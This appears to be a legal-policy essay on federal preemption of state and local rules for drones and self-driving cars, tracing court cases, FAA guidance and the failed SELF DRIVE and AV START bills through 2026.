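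Before the airplane, lawyers commonly held that a landowner's property extended upward without limit. *United States v. Causby* (1946) rejected that view. Thomas Lee Causby raised chickens beside an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina, that the military used during the Second World War. Landing bombers passed 83 feet above his property and 67 feet above his house. About 150 of his chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and he gave up the business. He and his wife sued the government for compensation, arguing that the flights had taken their property.

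The Causbys won by 5 votes to 2. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", since it would make every transcontinental flight a trespass. But he wrote that landowners must control "the immediate reaches" of the air above their land, and that flights take part of the owner's property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. Douglas saw no need to decide how high the immediate reaches extend. The planes over Causby's farm flew at 83 feet and the ordinary daytime minimum for airliners was 500 feet, so the case settled little about the air in between, where drones now fly.

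Douglas also wrote *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973). Burbank, California, had banned jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., which affected one scheduled flight, on Sunday nights. Congress had not expressly barred such curfews, but five justices inferred field preemption from the extent of federal control over aircraft noise. Douglas reasoned that if many cities followed Burbank, the FAA would lose the flexibility it needs to manage air traffic. The four dissenters, led by Justice William Rehnquist, thought that noise had long been a local matter and that Congress had never clearly taken it over.

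Several federal appeals courts have since held that air safety is also an exclusively federal field. Those rulings left open whether a city may regulate flights through the immediate reaches of the air above its residents' land to protect their rights under *Causby*.

### The 2012 statute and Part 107

In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to plan how to "safely accelerate" the entry of civil drones into the national airspace. It barred the agency from writing new rules for hobbyists' model aircraft and did not address state drone laws.

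States and cities soon began to pass their own drone laws. In December 2015 the FAA issued a fact sheet recommending that lawmakers consult the agency before restricting drones' altitude or flight paths, or requiring special equipment or training (sUAS News, *FAA Issues Fact Sheet on State and Local UAS Laws*, 2015). The FAA regarded zoning, privacy, trespass and police operations as generally matters for the states. Because advice to consult did not amount to saying that federal law forbade these restrictions, cities could reasonably conclude that the two levels of government would share responsibility for regulating drones.

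In June 2016 the FAA issued Part 107, its first general rule for small commercial drones, which covers those under 55 pounds. The rule normally keeps drones below 400 feet and within sight of the pilot or an observer, although the FAA can waive these limits. The agency considered adding a preemption clause but declined because preemption disputes "necessitate a case-specific analysis". It added that state law might be the best protection for privacy. The rule's preamble left preemption to the courts, whereas a decade earlier NHTSA had used its preambles to claim more preemption than its statute supported.

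### Singer v. City of Newton

Newton, a suburb of Boston, passed a drone ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Violators got one warning and then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a doctor who lived in Newton and held an FAA drone certificate, challenged four of its rules. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), federal trial judge William Young struck down all four.

Young first rejected Singer's broadest argument, that only the federal government may regulate drones. The FAA had written in the Part 107 preamble that states might regulate some aspects of drone use. Newton had argued that this passage gave cities authority over part of the subject. Young read it more narrowly, as a sign that the validity of each local rule would depend on whether it conflicted with federal law.

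The first rule required every owner to register each drone with the city clerk. Earlier in 2017 a federal appeals court had held that the FAA could not make hobbyists register, because of the 2012 ban on FAA rules for model aircraft, and Newton argued that cities could fill the gap. Young relied on the 2015 fact sheet, in which the FAA called federal registration the "exclusive means" of registering drones and barred states and cities from adding their own requirement without its approval. Newton had never asked for approval, and its rule covered commercial drones as well as hobbyists' drones. This part of the opinion is the weakest because Young gave a fact sheet nearly the force of a regulation, under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court narrowed two years later.

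Two more rules required pilots to get the owner's consent to fly below 400 feet over private land and the city's consent to fly at any height over city land. Young found the second rule invalid on its own because it had no upper limit and so reached into the navigable airspace. Part 107 kept drones below 400 feet, and all land in the city was either private or public, so together the two rules meant that a pilot could not fly anywhere in Newton without the landowner's consent. Young called this "essentially" a wholesale ban, which defeated Congress's instruction to bring drones into the airspace.

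The fourth rule banned flying beyond the operator's line of sight. Part 107 lets an observer watch the drone in the pilot's place and lets the FAA waive the line-of-sight requirement, while Newton allowed neither. Young quoted *Burbank* on the need for a uniform system and followed a 1989 decision of the federal appeals court for New England, which had struck down a Rhode Island law on drug tests for airline pilots. Both are field preemption cases, although he had just declined to find field preemption for drones. The two positions are compatible if the preempted field is air safety and drone regulation falls only partly within it.

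The rest of the ordinance, including bans on using a drone for surveillance and on interfering with crewed aircraft, stood because Singer had not challenged it. The surveillance ban probably would have survived a challenge. The ban on interfering with crewed aircraft is a flight safety rule, and its survival does not show that a city may enact one. Young told Newton it could redraft the rules he had struck down.

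Newton appealed and then asked the appeals court to dismiss the case, according to Rupprecht Law. *Singer* is therefore one trial judge's opinion and binds no other court, but it has been influential, partly because the FAA cites it.

### Why Congress never drew the line

Congress had come close to preempting local drone rules before Newton acted. In April 2016 the Senate voted 95 to 3 for an FAA bill that barred state and local laws "relating to" the design, registration, operation or maintenance of drones, including their altitude and flight paths. A savings clause preserved general laws on matters such as privacy, nuisance and negligence, as long as they did not single out drones. The bill would have barred all four of Newton's rules but still let a resident sue a drone pilot for nuisance. Organizations representing cities and state legislatures objected. The House did not pass the bill,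 and in July Congress extended the FAA's authority without the preemption clause.

In 2017, Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein sponsored the Drone Federalism Act with Republicans Mike Lee and Tom Cotton and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would instead have preserved the power of states and cities to set reasonable limits on the time, manner and place of drone flights below 200 feet. Lee's bills in 2019 and 2021 would also have strengthened local control over where drones take off and land. None of these bills became law.

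A line at 200 feet would give the immediate reaches a number, 71 years after Douglas declined to supply one, and pilots could program it into a drone. It would also leave the air from 200 to 400 feet free for transit. But a drone delivering a parcel has to descend through the lower layer, where it would be subject to the rules of every city on its route, and an emergency might force it down there at any point. Height is also a crude measure of intrusion. A drone that hovers outside a high apartment's bedroom window at 210 feet is more of a nuisance than one that crosses a cornfield at 150.

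In 2018 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, produced a draft on drones and tort law that made it a trespass to fly below 200 feet over someone's land without consent, even if the flight did no harm. The drone industry argued that this would make ordinary flights unlawful across the country. In 2019 the drafters replaced the 200-foot rule with a list of factors for deciding whether a flight had substantially interfered with the use of land, which is close to what *Causby* already provided. The commission never adopted a uniform act.

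The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 neither preempted nor protected state drone laws. In it, Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study which governments should regulate low-altitude flights. The GAO's 2020 report described the competing legal positions but did not resolve the disagreement. Lawyers also disputed whether Congress's power over interstate commerce extends to a hobbyist flying a drone a few feet above his own lawn.

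Politics explains much of this. Drone operators wanted one set of rules. Cities, senators worried about privacy, and conservatives who cared about property rights and state authority opposed them. Neither side could pass its version. Congress must renew the FAA's authority every few years, so leaders had a strong reason to drop a dispute that might delay the renewal bill.

### The pilot programme

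In October 2017 President Trump ordered DOT to create the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration Pilot Program, which paired state, local and tribal governments with drone companies. One stated aim was to test different ways of involving those governments in writing and enforcing federal drone rules. DOT chose ten governments in 2018, including the Choctaw Nation in Oklahoma, the city of Reno and the transportation departments of North Carolina, Kansas and North Dakota.

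The programme helped drone companies but produced no general rule on local power. Wing, a sister company of Google, worked with Virginia's team and in 2019 became the first drone operator to receive an FAA air carrier certificate. UPS began flying medical samples at a hospital in Raleigh, North Carolina. The local governments helped operators find useful routes, gain the public's trust and apply for federal waivers. Because these governments had volunteered to host drones, the programme was a poor test of what happens when a city wants to keep them out.

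The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the programme, which ended in 2020, as a test of integrating drones into the airspace. A successor called BEYOND ran until 2025. Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* that its second phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

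### The 2023 fact sheet

By 2023 at least 44 states had enacted drone laws. In July of that year the FAA and DOT replaced the 2015 guidance with the FAA's *Fact Sheet (2023) on State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The agencies' lawyers wrote that some readers had taken the earlier advice to consult the FAA as a sign that the agency did not believe in field preemption for drones. They rejected that reading and any "co-regulation" of safety or airspace with the states.

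The FAA's position depends on subjects and not on heights. Aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace are federal fields all the way to the ground, so a state may not regulate them at 10 feet, even by copying a federal rule. Outside those fields a state may regulate even if its law affects where drones fly, as long as drones can still make reasonable use of the air. (The drafters of the 2026 federal AI bills have tried a comparable division, between developing a model and using it.)

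A state drone law must therefore pass two tests, one of purpose and one of effect. States may not license drone pilots, set up traffic control, designate drone routes or require safety equipment, because each of these regulates flight. They may punish the use of drones for voyeurism, hunting or delivering drugs to prisons, and they may decide where drones take off and land. A privacy rule that bans low drone flights over a school will probably survive a preemption challenge, while one that bans drone flights over a whole city very likely will not.

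The FAA also adopted the language of *Causby*, saying that a state may penalize flights in the immediate reaches of a property if they substantially interfere with the owner's use of it. The agency did not give an altitude for the immediate reaches. Its examples of laws that raise preemption problems included a proposal to make every unauthorized flight below 350 feet a trespass. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2015, but the governor vetoed it.

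A drone carrying a parcel over a garden at 150 feet shows how the tests work. The city cannot order it to fly at 250 feet to protect people below, because that is a safety rule. The homeowner probably has no claim if the drone passes over once, for a few seconds. If it hovers over her patio every afternoon, she may have one under ordinary nuisance law or a statute written for drones. An operator that is an air carrier with federal authority to provide interstate transportation can also invoke the Airline Deregulation Act against state laws that significantly affect its prices, routes or services, even laws a hobbyist would have to obey. The city's most useful power is probably zoning, which lets it refuse a site for the depot.

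*New FAA Fact Sheet Clears the Air on Local Drone Regulation*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the FAA's fact sheet as an effort to "clip the wings" of state and local regulators. That description is right on most points, but the FAA relaxed its position on registration. In 2015 it told states that they could not add any registration requirement without its approval, and Young based his first holding on that position. The FAA now accepts state registration that is "ministerial" and does not regulate safety or airspace, so Newton might be able to defend a simple register today.

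A test of purpose is hard to rely on because lawmakers choose how to describe their purposes. California could not regulate nuclear safety but once blocked new nuclear plants for economic reasons, and a city can likewise present a safety rule as a privacy rule. The FAA's second test, which concerns a rule's effect, limits this but does not prevent it. The fact sheet is also only the agency's opinion, and a court will decide for itself how persuasive it is, as in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

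### National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw

A federal appeals court considered the new fact sheet within months. Texas makes it a crime to photograph people or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance. The law has at least 21 exemptions, including one for professors, but none for the press. Texas also bans drone flights at or below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues, and critical infrastructure such as refineries and power plants.

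A journalist and two press associations sued. A newspaper had offered one photographer, Brandon Wade, an assignment to document the construction of the Texas Rangers' ballpark. The team refused to give the newspaper permission, then hired Wade to film the construction for its own publicity and kept the copyright. A trial judge dismissed the preemption claim in 2020 but in 2022 held both sets of rules unconstitutional on other grounds.

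In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that the plaintiffs had standing to bring their free speech and preemption claims, but all their claims failed. Judge Don Willett held that the surveillance rules were a permissible way to protect privacy and that journalists have no special right to film private property from the air. He left open a challenge to a particular prosecution. The preemption claim concerned only the no-fly rules, so the court did not decide whether federal law displaces limits on drone photography.

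Willett began from the presumption against preemption, because public safety is a traditional concern of the states. He took the FAA's refusal to put a preemption clause in Part 107 as proof that it expected states to regulate alongside it. He found further support in the FAA's 2023 fact sheet, which gave low-altitude restrictions over certain infrastructure as an example of state rules that would probably be valid. The plaintiffs also argued that Texas was obstructing the federal goals of uniformity and exclusivity. Willett answered that the FAA "has never pursued such goals" for drones.

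That last step is hard to defend. In the fact sheet he cited, the FAA claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and airspace efficiency and rejects co-regulation of either. *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, also from Wiley, calls the court's misreading "especially problematic" because other judges may repeat it. Willett also went too far in writing that the fact sheet "expressly permitted" the Texas rules. The FAA's example was a restriction at lower altitudes that still let drones pass above. Drones usually may not exceed 400 feet, so the Texas rules leave a hobbyist no room to fly above a refinery.

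The Fifth Circuit's result is easier to justify than its reasoning. Texas exempts commercial operators who follow FAA rules at infrastructure sites and sports venues, so a delivery drone can still cross them. Texas also closed only particular places, not a whole city as Newton had. Newton could not rely on the presumption against preemption because it had conceded that aviation is traditionally a federal subject, while Texas persuaded the Fifth Circuit that the subject was public safety. A state defending a drone law will want to copy both Texas's narrow restrictions and its public safety argument.

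### Flight restrictions over infrastructure

When Congress dropped the preemption clause in July 2016, it gave the FAA 180 days to create a process for owners of sensitive sites to request drone restrictions. The FAA (2026) proposed one in May, more than nine years late. Under the proposed Part 74, the owner of a power plant or a chemical works, for example, could apply for a restriction after showing a need. Many commercial drones could still cross if they broadcast their identity and passed through quickly, and if the operator notified the site. In its cost estimate, the agency assumes that more than 9,000 facilities would obtain restrictions.

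By then 25 states had their own laws restricting drones near infrastructure, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication that favors preempting them. The FAA's proposed rule had no clause on what would happen to those laws, and the agency concluded that the rule "would not have federalism implications". The Drone Service Providers Alliance, which represents commercial pilots, asked the FAA to add a section preempting state restrictions based on closeness to infrastructure while preserving trespass, privacy, land use and nuisance law.

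Suppose the FAA adopts the rule without such a clause and then rejects an electrical substation's application because it thinks the public's right to fly there outweighs the risk, but state law bans flights over the substation. A pilot could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that the agency deliberately kept a choice open. The pilot's case would be stronger than the one in *McCraw* because the FAA would have weighed that specific site. But the state could answer with the agency's finding that the rule does not affect the division of power. The FAA can avoid years of such litigation by adding a one-sentence clause to the final rule.

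### Part 108 and the disputes of 2026

The larger change will come from Part 108, the FAA's planned rule for flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Companies have generally needed an individual waiver or exemption for these flights, which has made it hard to expand delivery and long inspections. Congress ordered the rule in 2024, and the FAA (2025) published a proposal in August 2025 that drew more than a million comments. It would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, to fly as high as 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025).

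The statutory deadline for the FAA's final Part 108 rule is December 7, 2026. As of December 3, the draft had been under White House review since July 10, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Much of the argument has been among airspace users. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, and the FAA reopened comments on that subject in January. The GAO has since found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions.

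The FAA's official summary of its proposed Part 108 covers drone design, operations and traffic management, but not state law. SkyTrade, a drone airspace company, tells local governments that the rule would give them no new powers but would put many more drones over them. Part 108 could still displace local rules through conflict preemption. A federal court struck down Newton's line-of-sight rule even though Part 107 itself normally required the pilot or an observer to see the drone. Once the FAA authorizes routine flights beyond line of sight, a city that bans them will be forbidding what federal law allows. Limits on takeoff sites and surveillance would be more likely to survive, since they do not regulate how a drone flies.

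Cities are unlikely to wait for the courts before restricting drones. Amazon is extending drone delivery to nearly 500 cities (Gunn, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*, 2026). In August the council of Wheat Ridge, Colorado, discussed banning drones over most of the city's public spaces (TechSpot, *Drones could be banned over most public spaces in this Colorado city*, 2026), which is close to the broad ban the FAA describes as very likely invalid. California lawmakers approved a narrower bill that restricts unauthorized flights within 400 feet of certain events (Walsh, *California Moves to Restrict Drones Near Large Outdoor Events*, 2026). It resembles the Texas stadium rule, but if its purpose is to keep drones from falling on the crowd, the FAA would say that it regulates a field reserved for the federal government.

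States can also challenge a federal decision in court instead of passing a law that federal rules might displace. In September, fifteen states and a Texas county sued the FAA, arguing that it had not adequately considered the environmental and safety effects of expanded drone operations, as Ryan (2026) reports in *States Sue FAA Over Drone Delivery Review*. Preemption is no defense to such a suit, because the states are asking the court to enforce the FAA's duties under federal law. If the states won, the FAA would probably have to repeat its review, which could delay deliveries but would not give cities the power to ban them.

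## Self-driving cars: state rules and failed federal bills, 2011 to 2018

With drones, the states and the FAA disagreed about who controlled the air near the ground. There was less to dispute with cars, because NHTSA regulated the vehicle and the states regulated the driver through licensing, traffic rules, insurance and penalties. Steptoe noted in *Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee's AV START Act Advances* that autonomous vehicles blur this division. When software drives, the driver is part of the vehicle, so a state that checks whether the software can make a safe left turn is both examining a driver and regulating how a vehicle performs.

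Governments disagreed about who was driving a self-driving car. In 2011 Nevada exempted people in self-driving cars from its texting ban by deeming them not to be operating the vehicle. California decided in 2012 that the operator was whoever sat in the driver's seat or, if the seat was empty, whoever switched the system on. In February 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the software as the driver when interpreting some of the federal motor vehicle safety standards. This did not resolve every problem, because the braking standard requires a foot control, which software cannot use.

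### Nevada and California

Calo (2011) knew of no law anywhere that prohibited driverless cars, according to *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*. Google was already testing them in California but still lobbied Nevada for a statute that expressly allowed them. The bill passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1. It ordered the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (2013), those rules had to include minimum safety standards, insurance requirements and limits on where companies could test.

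The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) set more detailed rules. A company could test an AV on public roads if it had $5 million in insurance or an equivalent and a licensed driver it had chosen sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. To let the public use its AVs, the company had to apply to the California DMV and certify that the car had an easily reached switch for the system, a cabin light showing when the system was on, an alert for system failures, and a separate device that saved at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision. The DMV could impose further requirements on cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

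These certifications concerned the vehicle, which NHTSA was supposed to regulate. Section 30103, the vehicle safety statute's preemption clause, probably allowed them because NHTSA had no standard for automated driving. California's legislators seem to have regarded their rules as temporary, since they provided that NHTSA's regulations would supersede the state's if the two conflicted.

### California's testing permits

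The DMV's testing rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations. Autoblog (2014) reported that a company could register ten vehicles and twenty drivers for a year for $150. The company had to train its test drivers, and the DMV could suspend or revoke its permit. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the company also had to report every accident involving a test vehicle and every disengagement, meaning that the automated system stopped driving during a test.

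The DMV published the disengagement reports, and journalists used them to rank companies, although the reports are a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in downtown San Francisco, and a cautious test driver will take over more often than a careless one. The reports were still useful because they let outsiders follow one company's progress and ask why its figures had changed.

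In December 2016, Uber started a self-driving service in San Francisco without a California permit. SB 1298 covered technology that could drive without a human's "active physical control or monitoring", and Uber argued that its cars fell outside that definition because its employees had to watch the road constantly. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona by truck and obtained a permit the following March.

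California adopted rules for testing with nobody in the car in February 2018. A company had to certify that it had tested the car's ability to drive itself, train remote operators and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* also lists a requirement that the car meet every federal motor vehicle safety standard or have an exemption from NHTSA. Even the most active state regulator therefore left it to NHTSA to decide whether a car could do without a steering wheel.

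### Arizona

Arizona attracted companies by requiring much less of them. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order telling state agencies to support AV testing. The state required no special permit and no disengagement reports. When Uber's cars arrived from San Francisco, Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads." On March 1, 2018, he issued another order letting companies operate cars with nobody aboard if they stated in writing that the cars met conditions such as being able to obey traffic laws and stop safely after a failure.

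On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The *New York Times* obtained internal documents showing that Uber had struggled to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions by its drivers in Arizona. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported an average of about 5,600 miles between interventions in California.

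The crash is weaker evidence for California's system than it may seem, because Uber's car had a trained employee in the driver's seat, as California would have required, and she was not watching the road. But if Arizona had required disengagement reports, its officials could have compared Uber with other companies before the crash instead of learning about its performance from a newspaper.

### NHTSA's 2016 policy

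NHTSA had meanwhile tried to restore the old division with advice. Its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, issued in September 2016, asked developers to send the agency a voluntary letter explaining how they had addressed 15 safety topics, including cybersecurity and how the car detects objects. The policy also included a model for the states, under which NHTSA would set and enforce safety standards and manage recalls. The states would license human drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic laws, and regulate insurance and liability.

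NHTSA strongly encouraged states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government. It also acknowledged that its own work would come to resemble driver licensing as equipment took over driving. But it could not compel states to comply, because its policy was not a safety standard and so preempted nothing under section 30103, just as the suspended braking rule preempted nothing in *Freightliner v. Myrick*. NHTSA advised any state that insisted on regulating performance to consult the agency and start from the federal guidance.

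Legal scholars call this arrangement advisory nonpreemption. An agency recommends how states should regulate, gives them a template and leaves them free to depart from it. Used well, it lets the agency act quickly while states try different rules and provide evidence for an eventual federal standard. The agency can also adopt ideas from states. NHTSA's model application for testing permits, for example, included the $5 million in insurance that California already required.

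California also showed why companies disliked the arrangement. In the autumn of 2016 its DMV proposed requiring companies to submit a safety letter that was voluntary under NHTSA's new policy, and carmakers objected that the state was turning advice into law. In September 2017 the Trump administration replaced the policy with a shorter one that urged states not to write the guidance into their statutes. The new policy was also only advice, so companies that wanted the states to stop had to ask Congress.

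### The SELF DRIVE Act

The House acted first, and its Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 3388, by 54 votes to 0 in July 2017, according to the National Law Review. The full House passed it by voice vote on September 6, under a procedure for uncontroversial bills that bars floor amendments.

The *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), a House bill printed in the Congressional Record, would have barred any state or local law "regarding the design, construction, or performance" of a highly automated vehicle unless it was identical to a federal standard. Highly automated vehicles included cars that can do all the driving at least some of the time, even if a person must be ready to take over. Unlike section 30103, the bill would have barred state rules even where NHTSA had no standard. California's requirement to save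 30 seconds of sensor data would have become void as soon as the bill became law.

The House bill would have let states keep a long list of powers, including registration, licensing, insurance, crash investigations and traffic. But it would still have preempted a state law on one of those subjects if the law was "an unreasonable restriction on the design, construction, or performance" of an AV. That exception would have led to lawsuits. For example, a state rule requiring a licensed human in the driver's seat regulates licensing, but it also makes it impossible to sell a car without a driver's seat.

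The bill kept the existing savings clause for damages suits and added that nothing in the section should be read to preempt common law claims. This favored injured people, but it may not have overruled *Geier v. American Honda*. A carmaker could still have argued, as Honda did, that a suit conflicted with a particular federal standard.

The House bill would have replaced state rules mostly with paperwork. NHTSA would have had two years to write a rule requiring each developer to explain how it was addressing safety, but could not have made a company wait for the agency to review the explanation before deploying its cars. The agency would also have had to publish a plan for new standards within a year and begin work on the first within 18 months, but the bill set no deadline for finishing one. Until a standard was finished, the main outside checks on how a self-driving car drove would have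 been jury verdicts and NHTSA's power to order recalls.

The bill also would have raised the limit on FMVSS exemptions, which companies usually need in order to sell cars without steering wheels. Existing law capped most exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. The House bill would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 a year after that. The manufacturer would have had to show that the exempted cars were at least as safe overall as ordinary ones.

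### The AV START Act

The Senate bill, S. 1885, had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, led by John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, “AV START”* (2017) describes how the parties fought during drafting over preemption, cybersecurity and whether to include trucks, which the bill left out.

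The Senate's *AV START Act* began with the same preemption language as the House bill. On October 4, 2017, the committee replaced it with an amendment from Thune, Peters and Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat. The amendment would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of an AV "with respect to" nine subjects on which manufacturers would have to report to NHTSA. These included system safety, data recording, crashworthiness and how the system took account of traffic laws. The ban on each subject would have ended when a federal standard covering it took effect, and section 30103 would then have applied as usual.

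Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specializes in automated driving, thought the Senate's clause was far broader than the House's, though its list of subjects made it look narrower. In Robohub's *The senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* (2017), he pointed out that the committee had dropped the House's list of protected state powers. He argued that, on a plain reading, a state could fine a human for speeding but not an automated car, and could not cancel the registration of an unsafe automated car.

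The sponsors could have answered that a speed limit regulates how people use cars, not how companies design them. That answer is weaker when the car chooses its own speed, and how an AV accounts for traffic laws was one of the nine subjects.

Smith also objected that the committee's bill could block damages suits. It provided that nothing in the new preemption clause would exempt anyone from liability, but made that provision "subject to" the clause itself. He compared this to forbidding someone to use the television and then allowing them, subject to that rule, to watch *The Simpsons*. If the senators had meant to protect lawsuits, they should have written "notwithstanding". A court might still have allowed the suits, since judges dislike reading a savings clause in a way that gives it no effect, and the Supreme Court has read similar words in a preemption clause as not covering jury verdicts.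 But an injured person would have had to litigate the point, perhaps for years.

The committee also cut the number of exempted vehicles to 15,000 in the first year, 40,000 in the second and 80,000 after that, and set the larger exemptions to end within ten years.

### Holds, a death and a demand about arbitration

Zimmermann (2018), in *Letter Outlines Concerns with AV Start Act*, reported that Democratic senators Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey had placed holds on the bill. A hold is a senator's notice that he or she will object to passing a bill without a full debate. Leaders can overcome it only with days of floor time and 60 votes. Feinstein and Blumenthal had also sponsored the 2017 bill to protect local control over drones.

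On March 14, 2018, the three senators and two colleagues, Kirsten Gillibrand and Tom Udall, wrote to Thune and Peters (Office of Senator Tom Udall, 2018). They accepted that AVs needed an interim framework until NHTSA knew enough to write standards, but objected that the bill "indefinitely preempts state and local safety regulations", even if NHTSA never wrote them. They asked for the preemption to expire on a set date, which would also have given carmakers a reason to want federal standards soon. They wanted AVs to be no more likely to crash than existing cars, and exemption caps to apply per company, not per model.

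Elaine Herzberg died in a crash in Tempe four days later. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration of AV START* (2018) announced a coalition's request that the Senate wait until the National Transportation Safety Board finished investigating that crash and others. The bill had to pass by the end of 2018, and the board did not issue its findings on Tempe until November 2019, so the delay alone would have defeated the bill.

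Because of the holds, supporters looked for a larger bill that Congress had to pass, so they could attach theirs to it. One candidate was the renewal of the FAA's authority. Congress had dropped drone preemption from an earlier renewal in 2016. In a June letter, posted as NSPE's *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2018), opponents objected to that plan and to exempting "potentially millions" of vehicles from safety rules. Congress passed the FAA law in October without the AV provisions.

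Trial lawyers also wanted the AV bill to ban arbitration clauses. In May 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems* that employers could enforce arbitration agreements that stopped workers from suing as a group. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* accused the trial lawyers' association of then holding up the bill for months to win the ban, which the free-market group considered at most a side issue. The group was right that companies of all kinds use such clauses. But the bill's defenders relied on damages suits to check AVs until NHTSA wrote standards, and a passenger who accepts an app's terms may give up the right to sue, though a pedestrian would have accepted no such terms.

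### The December compromise

Thune's staff circulated a new draft on December 3, 2018. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018) shows that the draft changed both passages Smith had criticized. The draft specified that "design, construction, or performance" did not include compliance with traffic laws, and it deleted the words "subject to" from the liability clause. The draft also barred companies from forcing people into arbitration over deaths or injuries until a federal standard covered the part of the design at issue.

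The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018) lists more concessions. NHTSA would have to start writing standards on all the reporting subjects. Manufacturers would have to test whether their systems detected pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Makers of partly automated cars, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road, would have to publish safety reports, as the five senators had asked.

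Four examples, applied to each text, show how much the states stood to gain or lose:

| State rule | Section 30103 | House bill | Senate committee bill | December 2018 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save sensor data before a crash | Probably valid until a federal standard covers it | Void unless identical to a federal standard | Void until a federal standard takes effect, then only if identical | Same as the committee bill |
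| Carry $5 million in insurance | Valid | Valid unless an unreasonable restriction | Probably valid, but no longer listed as protected | Probably valid |
| Fine an AV's operator for speeding | Valid | Valid unless an unreasonable restriction | Doubtful | Valid |
| Pay damages for a defective driving system | Valid unless it conflicts with a federal standard | Same, with an added savings clause | Doubtful | Same, with a clearer savings clause |

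The draft left out the senators' first request. The ban on state safety rules still had no expiry date, and the draft required NHTSA to begin writing standards but not to finish them. A state that wanted its own requirement for sensors, for example, could have been blocked indefinitely, even if NHTSA never finished a standard.

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said on Monday, December 3 that it could support the new language on lawsuits and arbitration. By Friday it had read the rest of the draft and opposed it because it thought several new sections would harm consumers and road users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Thune said the group had been a "big part of the equation" for winning Democratic votes. Without broad support, leaders had little reason to attach the bill to a spending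 measure that was already in trouble over President Trump's border wall, and the Senate passed that measure without it. On December 19 Thune told a reporter, "You can put a nail in that coffin," according to Dodge (2018), in *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*.

Each side blamed the other. Some backers complained that opponents kept revising their demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *Departing Congress leaves self-driving cars without direction*. The trial lawyers' change of position within a week supports that complaint. The five senators' demands were more consistent. They had asked in March for an expiry date, which the sponsors never offered. Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018) quotes a Toyota official who called the outcome "a missed opportunity", and some supporters later argued that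 people died as a result. Consumer groups celebrated because they thought the bill would have put unproven cars on the road without enough oversight.

The House text might have had a better chance in the Senate than the committee's version. It protected traffic laws and lawsuits more clearly, and the sponsors spent 2018 restoring much of what the committee had removed. But like the committee's version, the House text had no expiry date, and it allowed more exemptions.

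### How state rules spread

While Congress debated, states borrowed from one another's laws. The Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* reports that the early model, which assumed a human behind the wheel, inspired the next 19 states and Washington, D.C., and that a handful copied California's laws almost word for word. Some states later loosened their rules. Nevada had once ordered its DMV to set minimum safety standards, but under Nevada Revised Statutes' *Adoption of regulations to authorize operation and testing; requirements* (2020), the DMV may write rules only if they "do not impose additional requirements" on AVs.

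Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, compared the self-driving car laws that states passed from 2010 to 2023, using a collection from the National Conference of State Legislatures. They recorded which states had laws on six subjects: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. California had laws on all six, Florida, Michigan and Nevada had laws on five, and ten states had none. Eighteen states had authorized testing, but only five had privacy laws. The researchers found northeastern states cautious and southern states such as Texas and Florida more permissive. They concluded that the variety was costly for manufacturers but let states learn from one another.

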